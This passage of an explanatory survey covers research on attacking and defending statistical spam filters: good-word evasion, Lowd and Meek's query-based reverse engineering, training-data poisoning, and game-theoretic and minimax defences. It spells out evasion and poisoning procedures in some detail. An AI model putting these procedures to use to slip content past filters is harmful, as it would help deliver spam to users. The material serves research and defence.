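Members of the SpamBayes developers' mailing list doubted these results in a discussion titled *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Kenny Pitt (2004) pointed out that the test message had almost no headers, the lines recording a message's sender, subject and route. Real spam passes through several mail servers that add headers, which SpamBayes uses as evidence. He also expected public collections of ham to contain more common words than one person's mail. Tony Meyer (2004) added that the spam and ham came from different collections, and that Wittel and Wu had removed spam-like words from the list, leaving only words they considered neutral or good.

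Jeff Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his own SpamBayes database and found few that were clear evidence of ham. The best word from the body of messages was "use", which occurred in 248 spam and 345 ham messages. But a word's weight depends on the share of spam and the share of ham that contain it, not on the number of messages. Epler's database probably held more spam than ham ("the" occurred in 1,886 spam and 1,101 ham messages), so some of the words may have been better evidence of ham than the raw counts suggest.

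Meyer then repeated the experiment. The table shows how many of 1,000 versions SpamBayes labelled spam, unsure and ham after common words were added.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, his own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 772 / 228 / 0 | 28 / 933 / 39 | 792 / 208 / 0 |
| 50 | 16 / 984 / 0 | 7 / 674 / 319 | 657 / 343 / 0 |
| 100 | 0 / 57 / 943 | 0 / 219 / 781 | 505 / 495 / 0 |
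| 200 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 14 / 986 | 387 / 613 / 0 |
| 400 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 25 / 975 | 173 / 827 / 0 |

When Meyer trained SpamBayes on public mail, it did about as badly as Wittel and Wu had reported, and worse when the spam contained 50 extra words. When he trained it on his own mail, it never labelled any version of the advertisement as ham, and two other ways of choosing the training messages gave the same result. He used the same nearly headerless message throughout, so the difference can be explained by the training mail but not by the missing headers. This supports Graham's argument that personal filters are hard to attack by guessing. But even Meyer's own filter became unsure about half of the messages with 100 extra words, and his experiment didn't show how much a full set of headers would have helped.

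### Choosing better words for a shared filter

A large mail provider with one filter for all its users doesn't have the protection of personal training data. Lowd and Meek studied this case in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users had received later, in the first week of May 2004.

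They trained two linear classifiers, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (also known as logistic regression), on almost 290,000 features. Naive Bayes estimates each weight from its own counts, while maximum entropy adjusts all its weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible. They set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a very high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When the filters wrongly blocked only 5%, they were more vulnerable to good words, as expected with a higher threshold.

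To compare attacks, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights totaled −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. For each attack, they used the typical weight of the words it supplied to calculate how many words this would take.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
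|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number is enough | no number is enough | none |
| Frequent English words | 898 | 845 | none |
| Words frequent in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | none |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The first three attacks are passive. Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because by 2004 so many spammers were doing it that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding common words helped messages get past the filter, but it took hundreds of them.

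The third attack was much better. It ranks words by how frequent they are in ordinary English text compared with spam. Naive Bayes computes its weights in nearly the same way, so the spammer is in effect training a rough copy of the filter on data anyone can collect. The choice of English text mattered a lot, and the table gives only the best result for each filter. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes, with 112 words, but the worst against the maximum entropy filter, with 735. For messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the figures were 257 and 149. Without feedback, a spammer would not know which list to use.

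The last two attacks are active: they assume that the spammer can send test messages and see how the filter labels them, for instance through his own account with the provider. He starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, then removes words from the legitimate one and adds words from the spam until the label changes. On the example filter, he might start with "thesis Tuesday" and "free refinance". Removing "thesis" and then "Tuesday" leaves an empty message with a score of 0, which the filter still labels legitimate. Adding "free" raises the score to +2, which makes the message just barely spam.

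Next he adds each word in the dictionary to this message, one at a time. "Free meeting" scores 0 and "free thesis" scores −1, so both pass as ham, and he knows that "meeting" and "thesis" are good words. "Free Tuesday" scores +1 and is still classified as spam, so he misses "Tuesday", whose weight is too small to change the result.

To find the best words, the spammer also needs to compare their weights. He adds a known bad word and a known good word to the borderline message together. If it passes, the good word outweighs the bad one, and repeating this with different bad words separates strong good words from weak ones. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million spams through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. In a separate paper, they studied the related problem of getting a single message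 past a filter with as few changes as possible.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was far more vulnerable to active attacks. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median spam message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

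### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could catch this spam by looking for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer could use ordinary paragraphs from the web that contained the same good words. Giving inconsistent answers to test messages would not help much, since the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. The only remedy they found effective was retraining the filter frequently.

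In their experiment, a simulated spammer added up to 100 words at random from a list of 1,000 good ones, stopping once the message passed the filter. When the spammer used the list of best words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter 99.9% less. Lowd and Meek then altered the spam among 5,000 test messages in the same way, added multiple copies of these messages to the training set to give them more weight, and retrained the filters. On another 5,000 messages, the amount of spam each filter blocked differed by less than 1.5% from the amount it had blocked before the attack.

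This test was optimistic because the spammer kept using the same word list after the filter had learned from it, and because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. They acknowledged that the defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which they assumed and hoped was possible. Graham-Cumming's summary that retraining prevented all the attack types is too broad, because this experiment covered only the active attacks.

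### Two meanings of "Bayesian poisoning"

Many people at the time called any addition of words to spam "Bayesian poisoning", whether or not it affected the filter's training. Graham-Cumming used "poisoning" both for attacks that get spam delivered and for attacks that cause false positives. Vendors' opinions on whether poisoning worked tended to favor their own products. He noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said it worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

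Adding good words to get a message through is evasion, because it doesn't change the filter's weights, whereas poisoning does. The attack by Stern, Mason and Shepherd is harder to classify, because the spammer adds good words just as in evasion, but the damage comes from training the filter on those messages.

Stern and colleagues took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. They drew words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common in English and added 100 to the body of every spam and two to its subject line. They did this in both the training and test sets for a naive Bayes filter. Without the added words, the filter caught 99.6% of the spam, and 84.7% of the messages it marked as spam were spam. With them, it caught 100% of the spam, but only 67.1% of the messages it marked were spam. When the filter used only its most informative features, that share fell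 from 94.5% to 84.5%.

No spam got through, so the attempt at evasion failed. But common words had become evidence of spam, and the full filter blocked more legitimate messages as a result. Based on the percentages, the number rose from about 87 to about 235.

The same thing can happen to the example filter. "Meeting" occurs in 10 of its 1,000 spam messages and 40 of its 1,000 ham messages. If spammers add the word to another 150 of the spam messages and the user trains the filter on them, the word's weight rises from −2 to +2. The colleague's note about free lunch after the meeting on Tuesday then scores +3 instead of −1, and the filter blocks it.

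This counts as poisoning because it works by changing the weights. Unlike Kearns and Li's adversary, the spammer needs no false labels. The user correctly marks each message as spam, and the filter learns to associate the innocent words in it with spam. The same message can first evade the filter and then distort the weights when the user reports it. A SpamAssassin presentation of September 2004 listed the attack under the heading "Bayes Evasion Theory", even though it described users being forced to train their filters on the altered spam.

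The attack also exploits retraining, which Lowd and Meek recommended as a defence. Wittel and Wu had already asked for tests of whether retraining on spam full of common words would cause more false positives. Stern and colleagues suggested moving a word's spam probability towards 0.5 if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Common words would then count for little as evidence for or against spam, while the names of friends would keep their full weight.

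They did not expect to see the attack soon, because a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would change only slowly, and all the major spammers would have to take part. Each spammer would do better by leaving the common words out of his own messages while the others kept theirs in, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Four years later, in *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) told the SpamBayes mailing list that he had not seen spammers using such attacks.

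### What spammers actually sent

By January 2004, spammers commonly added words to get their messages past filters. Delio (2004) reported in *Wired* that Anthony Baxter, a SpamBayes developer, found a paragraph or two of random text in at least half the spam he looked at. Until shortly before then, he had seen it in one or two messages a week.

Larger samples show how common evasion was in general. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two sets of spam from Hotmail, collected about a year apart. According to an attendee's notes on an Apache wiki, the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. Graham-Cumming analysed 28 million messages that Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004 at addresses set up to attract spam. About 80% used at least one trick. Sophos sold spam filters and stood to gain if the problem looked serious, but the Hotmail sample,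 which came from volunteers who labelled random selections of their own mail, also suggests that evasion was common.

Both studies counted what spammers sent but did not measure how much of it got through. Padding does not seem to have defeated the filters. Blosser and Josephsen (2004) reported in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that a learned filter shared by a whole company still blocked 98% to 99% of spam, even though this kind of filter should be the easiest to attack.

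In 2006, Pu and Webb compared spammers' tricks to biological species, with some becoming extinct and others surviving alongside the filters that could detect them. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), using 169,274 messages from five years. Both pairs of researchers used SpamAssassin's rules to detect the tricks, so they could count only those that already had a rule.

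In Graham-Cumming's data, comments inserted into words became less common during the ten months, and the share of spam without any tricks grew. He thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot, and he predicted that the cleverer ones would use fewer of them in 2005. Many spammers turned to pictures. Kaspersky, another security company, called 2006 the year of graphics in spam, and the conference talk *The game goes on* (2006) described spammers putting the entire message in attached images that they varied at random.

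## Classification as a game between filter and spammer

By 2004, spammers were abandoning tricks that filters had learned to recognise, and developers were retraining their filters to catch the replacements. Existing methods for learning from changing data treated the changes as unrelated to the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the exchange between spammer and filter as a mathematical game, in which each player's payoff depends on both players' moves. The aim was a filter that could anticipate the spammer's next disguise, so that people would not have to repair it by hand after every new trick.

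### The players and their payoffs

The players are the filter and the spammer. The filter receives a payoff for each message, based on its label and whether the message is really spam. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the filter earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 1 point for missing spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message. The model can also subtract points for measuring a feature. This penalty is negligible for e-mail, but the researchers expected it to matter in counter-terrorism, where collecting information can take many people and expensive equipment.

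The spammer earns a payoff for each spam that gets through and incurs a cost for changing it. Each possible change to a feature has its own cost, and the spammer's total cost is the sum for the changes he makes. This cost can represent effort or lost effectiveness, since a message that customers can't read won't sell anything. The spammer cannot change other people's legitimate mail.

Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only his own. Dalvi and colleagues stated that one always exists if every change either reduces the spammer's utility by the same fixed amount or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in general there are far too many strategies to search. The example filter's five words allow 32 messages, and there are 2³², or about four billion, ways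 to label them. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays perfectly.

The players therefore take turns. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, trained on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer finds the best disguise against this filter, and the filter then adopts the best reply to that disguise.

### The cheapest disguise

To get a message past naive Bayes, the spammer has to bring its score down to the threshold. The amount by which the score exceeds the threshold is the message's gap. Each possible change i takes rᵢ points off the score and costs cᵢ. If dᵢ is 1 when the spammer makes the change and 0 when he doesn't, his problem is to

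minimise Σ cᵢdᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢdᵢ ≥ gap

with at most one change to each feature. He uses the resulting disguise only if it costs less than a delivered message is worth to him.

Suppose the spammer gains 20 points for each delivered message, loses 1 for each word added, and loses 3 for each word misspelled, because misspellings put off some customers. The example filter gives "Free refinance" a score of +5 and has a threshold of 0, so the gap is 5.

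| Change to "free refinance" | Points taken off | Cost | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| add "thesis" | 3 | 1 | spam |
| add "thesis" and "meeting" | 5 | 2 | ham |
| misspell "refinance" and add "meeting" | 5 | 4 | ham |
| misspell both words | 5 | 6 | ham |

The disguise that loses the spammer the fewest points adds "thesis" and "meeting" and leaves him with 18 points. If a delivered message were worth only 1 point to him, he would send the advertisement unchanged and the filter would block it.

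When all added words cost the same, the spammer can add the best good words first. When costs differ, starting with the word that has the lowest cost per point can lead to a higher total than necessary. Suppose "Tuesday" costs 1 and "meeting" costs 3, and a message containing only "free" scores 2 points above the threshold. "Tuesday" has the lowest cost per point, at 1, but adding it leaves the message 1 point above the threshold. Adding "meeting" too brings the total cost to 4, whereas "meeting" alone would have been enough at a cost of 3.

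This is a form of the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case of it quickly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore rounded the weights to whole units. Their program finds the lowest-cost way to remove one unit, then two, and so on up to the gap, reusing earlier answers. Rounding makes the result approximate, but using finer units can bring it as close to the true minimum as needed.

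### How the filter replies

The adapted filter no longer takes a message at face value. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into the message it has received. If A(x) is the disguised version of an original message x, the probability of receiving message x′ from a spammer is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

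The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. The probabilities for ham stay the same, since nobody disguises ham.

The message "free refinance thesis meeting" scores 0 on the old filter, which means odds of 1 to 1 that it is spam, so it passes as ham. At the rates in the example's table, about 12,500 in every million spam messages would end up in this form, and nearly all of them would have started as "free refinance". Fewer than one ham message in a million would contain these four words and not "Tuesday". The adapted filter therefore gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 that the message is spam.

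Checking every possible original would take too long with a real vocabulary. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only originals one change away from the received message worked well. In the example, these are "free refinance thesis" and "free refinance meeting", which alone give odds of about 300 to 1.

The same reasoning helps legitimate senders. The old filter blocked the message from a brother who wanted to refinance and would call on Tuesday, because it scored +2. A spammer with that text would have added "thesis" for 1 point to get it through, so the adapted filter classifies the unaltered message as legitimate and delivers it. But it would also deliver a plain "free refinance" from a spammer who hadn't disguised it, because the formula assumes that any spammer would have altered the message and so gives it no chance of being spam.

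### Results on two mail collections

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of email. One was Ling-Spam, the 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams that Stern and colleagues also used. The other had 642 legitimate messages and 789 spams. They simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add up to 20 words, with a penalty of 1 for each. The second could add up to 200 characters and was penalized for each character. The third could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, so that the advertisement kept its meaning.

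The table gives the results on Ling-Spam. Each cell shows the number of missed spams, followed by the number of blocked legitimate messages.

| Filter and attack | Blocked ham costs 10 | Blocked ham costs 100 | Blocked ham costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adapted filter, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
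| Naive Bayes, added characters | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adapted filter, added characters | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Adapted filter, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Adding twenty words got every spam past naive Bayes. Against this attack, the adapted filter missed about as many spams as naive Bayes had missed before it. The adapted filter was less successful when words were replaced with synonyms, but it still caught more than half of the spam. On the second collection, where spam made up a larger share of the mail, the attacks made the average payoff of naive Bayes negative.

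Dalvi and colleagues reported their main results as average payoffs, which can exaggerate the difference between the filters. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000 points, the average payoff under the added-words attack is about 0.32 for naive Bayes and 0.89 for the adapted filter. About three-fifths of this difference comes from a single legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked.

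A more serious limitation is that the simulated spammer used exactly the strategy, prices and spending limit that the filter was designed for. Dalvi and colleagues published no figures for the adapted filter on undisguised spam, which, judging from the formula, it would probably handle badly.

### One round or many

Later accounts differ on how often the filter adapts. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe a single-shot game. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe a filter that its developers retrain repeatedly on simulated attacks, and compare this retraining to the later practice of training neural networks on adversarial examples. The first description fits the main method and all the results in the table, because each player moves once and the filter calculates its reply from the original, clean training mail.

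Biggio and Roli's description is closer to a short additional experiment in which Dalvi and colleagues continued the game for several rounds. At the end of each round, they trained a new naive Bayes model on the disguised messages, using the labels the adapted filter had assigned. The spammer's next disguise and the filter's response were both based on this model.

The adapted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. For example, once the spammer added "thesis" to all his messages, the next model would no longer treat it as a good word, so he would stop using it. The word would then become rare in spam, and the following model would treat it as a good word again.

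### What the spammer knows about the filter

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knew all of the other's payoffs and costs, and that the spammer knew every weight in the original filter. They admitted that this was unlikely in practice but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. They left imprecise knowledge for later work. Lowd and Meek soon studied spammers who have to learn about the filter by sending test messages.

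Kantarcioglu and colleagues objected to a different assumption, that the spammer responds to the old naive Bayes filter rather than the adapted one. In the example, a spammer who knew about the adaptation would do best to send "free refinance" undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues had a partial defence, because in the repeated game the spammer planned against a naive Bayes model that performed almost as well as the adapted filter it imitated. But equally accurate filters can have different weaknesses, and a spammer who studies the imitation will miss any that only the real filter has.

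Kantarcioglu and colleagues proposed looking directly for the end state of the game. In their version, the attacker first chooses how to transform his messages, and the developer then builds the best filter for the transformed mail. The attacker foresees this and chooses the transformation that will earn him the most after the filter has adapted. Neither side then has a reason to change.

Kantarcioglu and colleagues simulated the game on artificial data with six numerical features. Each spam message that got through earned the attacker 1 point, minus a penalty proportional to how much he had changed it. When both kinds of filtering error counted equally, he earned an average of 0.19 points per message without changing anything. He could raise this to 0.50 if changes carried no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, he gained almost nothing by disguising his messages. The search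 method could have missed better disguises, so these figures are lower limits. The researchers concluded that developers should favor features that are hard to change, such as the network address a message comes from, over the words in it.

### Preparing for the worst case

A developer who doesn't know how difficult each change is for the spammer can prepare for the most harmful changes within some limit. Under this minimax strategy, the developer chooses the filter whose worst possible result is least bad. Globerson and Roweis (2006) applied it in *Nightmare at Test Time* to an opponent who can delete up to K features from each message, for example by misspelling words.

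They started from the support vector machine (SVM), a method for choosing the weights of a linear classifier. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for ham, the SVM's loss on a training message is

max(0, 1 − y × score)

The loss is zero when a message's score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1 point, and grows as the score moves the wrong way. The SVM minimises the total loss plus a penalty for large weights. This penalty, called regularisation, keeps the SVM from relying too much on chance patterns in the training data.

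Globerson and Roweis replaced the loss on each message with its value after the most harmful deletion of K features. This deletion is easy to find, because it removes the K features that contribute most to the correct label. If K is 1, the opponent removes "refinance" from "free refinance", and the score falls from +5 to +2. If the two words had equal weights of 2.5, the worst deletion would leave +2.5. Training against deletions therefore favours filters that spread their weight over many words.

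The spam experiments used training sets of only 50 messages. On one public collection, the method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when no features were missing. On mail from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, with 185 features, it outperformed the SVM when up to 20 features were deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. These tests deleted features at random, but a real opponent would choose more damaging deletions. The method also offers no protection against added good words, because it only guards against deleted features. Biggio and Roli mention later minimax methods that also covered insertion.

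Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that ordinary regularisation already protects against a certain kind of opponent. He can shift the features of the training messages in any direction, as long as the sizes of all his shifts add up to no more than c. If no linear classifier can separate the training spam from the ham perfectly, then

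largest total loss he can cause = total loss without shifts + c × ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights. With straight-line distance, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 5.2 for the example filter. A shift of size 1 can change a message's score by at most ‖w‖, so the opponent can add at most c × ‖w‖ to the total loss. He can reach this maximum by applying the whole shift to a message that is already on the wrong side of the threshold, where every further point adds to the loss. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights.

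The right penalty depends on how the opponent's changes are measured. If the measure is the sum of the changes to individual features, as when a spammer's changes are counted word by word, ‖w‖ becomes the largest single weight, which is 3 in the example. Penalising only the largest weight again produces a filter that spreads its weight evenly. The theorem also helps explain Lowd and Meek's finding that spammers needed more good words when the maximum entropy filter had a stronger preference for small weights.

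But this theorem limits the opponent's total change across all the messages, while a spammer can alter every message he sends. If each of m messages can shift by c, the total shift can reach mc, and a penalty that covers it could be m times as large. Xu and colleagues considered such a penalty too conservative, and pointed out that ordinary regularisation often works better when the disturbances are neutral noise. Deliberate evasion isn't neutral, so their theorem does not show that an ordinary SVM is safe from spammers.

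### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Minimax methods assume that whatever harms the filter benefits the spammer equally. This is too pessimistic if the spammer wants to make money and doesn't care how many legitimate messages the filter loses. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) gave each player a separate cost function and looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If there were several equilibria, each player might choose a strategy from a different one, and the combination of strategies could be arbitrarily bad for both.

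One of the conditions had a faulty proof. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, reported that Kanzow had found the error, and proved a revised theorem. Their model penalizes the filter for large weights and the senders of mail for changing their messages. If all messages count equally, the theorem applies if the product of the two penalty strengths is greater than 1. When this condition held in experiments on real mail, the algorithm reached the same equilibrium from every random starting point. It still did so when the product was as little as a quarter of the required value, but below that some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

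A Nash equilibrium suits a game in which each player moves without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a move first, knowing that the other will see it and make the best reply. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer had the filter move first and the spammer reply, reversing the order that Kantarcioglu and colleagues had used.

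Both orders of play occur with spam, since a spammer can test a filter already in use and a developer can retrain the filter on spam that has already arrived. Brückner and colleagues considered the Stackelberg model usually too pessimistic, because mail providers do not publish full details of their defences. They recommended treating the contest as a series of games with simultaneous moves if the developer can keep adding the spammer's latest messages to the training data.

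### Whether spammers have the payoffs in these games

All of these equilibria depend on the payoffs that researchers assign to the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues themselves decided that the spammer gains 20 points for a delivered message and loses 1 point for each added word. Since real spammers could hide added words in white text, the true penalty may have been close to zero. In the simulations by Kantarcioglu and colleagues, this penalty determined whether disguises were worth using. Whether a filter can stay effective therefore depends largely on the penalty, which none of these researchers measured on real spammers.

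Biggio and Roli doubted that real attackers pursue the objectives these games give them, since attackers, unlike board game players, don't follow fixed rules. They suggested checking the models against observed attacks and correcting any errors.

Brückner and colleagues had already had difficulty estimating how strongly spammers avoid changing their messages. They trained filters on older mail, using different values for this reluctance, and tested them on newer mail. The value made almost no difference on the newer mail, although it mattered for mail that arrived later still, so they settled for a fixed value that had generally worked well. Because they could not be sure that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, they also ran tests in which they altered the spam themselves to match one.

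## Finding cheap evasions by querying an unknown filter

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game knew every weight in the filter, so he could calculate his cheapest disguise before sending anything. A real spammer sees only whether a test message gets through. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages he would need to find a disguise that costs little more than the cheapest one. They called this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

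### What the attacker knows and what he wants

In each query, the attacker sends the filter any message he chooses and learns whether the filter labels it spam or ham. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He knows which features the filter uses but not their weights. The filter does not change during the attack.

He also has an ideal message x*, such as the advertisement with the best sales pitch. Any other message costs him more the further it departs from this one:

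cost(x) = Σ aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek called this a linear cost function. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is uniform. If the features also record only whether a word is present, the cost is the number of words added or removed.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts. A class of filters is ACRE k-learnable if a single method can find an accepted message that costs at most k times this minimum. The method must work for every filter in the class and every cost function of the given kind. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of these quantities. Trying every message would break this limit, because 500 words allow more than 10^150 possible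 messages. The definition does not limit how long the attacker computes between queries.

The attacker needs only one good message, and it doesn't matter to him how the filter treats most of the others. He may therefore not need a complete copy of the filter, although having one would let him search for the cheapest accepted message without sending any more queries. If all messages cost him the same, for example, the accepted message he started with is already optimal. His task also differs from PAC learning, in which a learner must be right about most examples from some distribution.

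This kind of attack still fails against some filters. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker starts with the one less useful to him, he can find the other only by luck or by an exponentially long search. An attacker can work out other filters with very few queries. For example, a filter might block messages only if they contain "free" and "refinance" but not "thesis". Starting from a blocked message, the attacker adds or removes one word at a time, undoing each change before trying the next. The three words that change the answer make up the whole rule, and with a vocabulary of five words he needs only five queries.

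### Linear filters with continuous features

Lowd and Meek proved that if a linear classifier's features can take any numerical value, an attacker with a linear cost function can find an evasion whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above 0. They call such classifiers ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable. Their method estimates the ratios between the classifier's weights.

Suppose the example filter multiplied each weight by the amount of the word in the message, and this amount could be any number, even a fraction or a negative one. As in the search for good words, the attacker changes one of his two messages into the other, word by word, until the filter's answer changes. The last word he changed, say "free", must have a nonzero weight. He adjusts the amount of "free", halving the range of possible values each time, until the message is almost exactly at the threshold. He then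 removes one more unit of "free", which brings the score to about −2, although he cannot see the score.

From this message, he changes each of the other words in turn until the answer flips. He finds each flip with a line search, taking larger and larger steps until he crosses the threshold, then repeatedly halving the interval to locate the crossing point. The answer flips after a change of 2/3 of a unit in "refinance" or "thesis", 1 unit in "meeting" and 2 units in "Tuesday". The size of a word's weight is inversely proportional to the change needed, so these weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 times as large as that of "free". The direction of each change tells him whether the word counts for or against spam.

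These ratios are all he needs, since multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. If the cost function is linear, he can change only the feature that moves the score furthest per unit of cost. "Free refinance" scores +5. If all words cost the same, adding 5/3 units of "thesis" will get it through at a cost of about 1.67, and no other disguise costs less. If "meeting" cost half as much as the others, he would add 2.5 units of "meeting" instead, at a cost of 1.25. The number of queries per word grows only logarithmically with the accuracy he wants and the ratio between the weights.

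### Linear filters with yes-or-no features

Most spam filters of the time recorded only whether a word was present, which rules out line searches. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features it can be very hard even to tell whether a word matters. Suppose the example filter had a sixth word with a weight of +0.5. All the other weights are whole numbers, so this word changes the label only when the rest of the message scores exactly 0, as "free meeting" does. Such a message is easy to find with five other words, but with hundreds of words and large weights, the search becomes the subset sum problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, even when the weights are known.

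The attacker doesn't need this knowledge. Lowd and Meek showed that if all changes count equally, he can always find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts with a message the filter accepts and lists the changes that would turn his advertisement into it. He then tries to undo one of these changes, or to replace two of them with a single new one, and keeps the result whenever the filter still accepts the message. He stops when no such step works.

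The table shows some of the attacker's queries for an advertisement consisting of the word "refinance", starting from the accepted message "Tuesday meeting". The attacker sees the filter's answers but not its scores.

| Message sent | Score | Answer | Changes from "refinance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday meeting | −3 | ham | 3 |
| refinance Tuesday meeting | 0 | ham | 2 |
| refinance meeting | +1 | spam | 1 |
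| refinance Tuesday | +2 | spam | 1 |
| refinance thesis | 0 | ham | 1 |

He can put "refinance" back, but after that he needs both "Tuesday" and "meeting". Replacing the two with "thesis" leaves a single change.

The method always gets within a factor of two of the cheapest disguise. Suppose the cheapest disguise needs m changes, and the attacker has stopped with more than 2m. The advertisement exceeds the threshold by some gap, which the m changes together close, so the best of them closes at least 1/m of it. If any one of the attacker's changes is left out, the others cannot close the gap, because otherwise he would have undone that change. At least 2m changes remain, enough for m pairs, so some pair closes less than 1/m of the gap. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest disguise would still get the message through, which contradicts the assumption that the attacker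 had no steps left. If the two disguises share changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

The guarantee applies only to uniform costs, which count every change equally. This is a crude measure of what a spammer loses, because deleting "refinance" from the advertisement in the table counts as one change even though it leaves him with an empty message.

### The test on two Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tried this method on the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters from their study of good words. A real spammer would not know all of the nearly 290,000 features, so they let the simulated spammer use only a list of English words. The three lists they tried contained 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 words chosen at random. The spammer could alter anything in the bodies of his two starting messages only during the initial search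 for a word that changed the filter's answer.

They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list. To save queries, the program recorded which changes had already failed and tested far fewer pairs, while keeping the factor-of-two guarantee.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
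| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Even in the worst run, the disguise needed only 50% more word changes than the minimum, while the guarantee allowed up to 100% more. The maximum entropy filter was again easier to evade, because it had more words with large weights. Using a short list of words worked almost as well as using the whole dictionary and took about a tenth of the queries.

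These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek expected that he would probably succeed in these cases by altering the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called the algorithms practical and suggested sending the queries in parallel. "Practical" seems optimistic for the dictionary attack on naive Bayes. To disguise one message, it typically needed more than twice the number of queries they had considered reasonable for a mailing of ten million. They acknowledged that they had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that a spammer who knew something about e-mail would need far fewer queries.

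### Filters with one convex class

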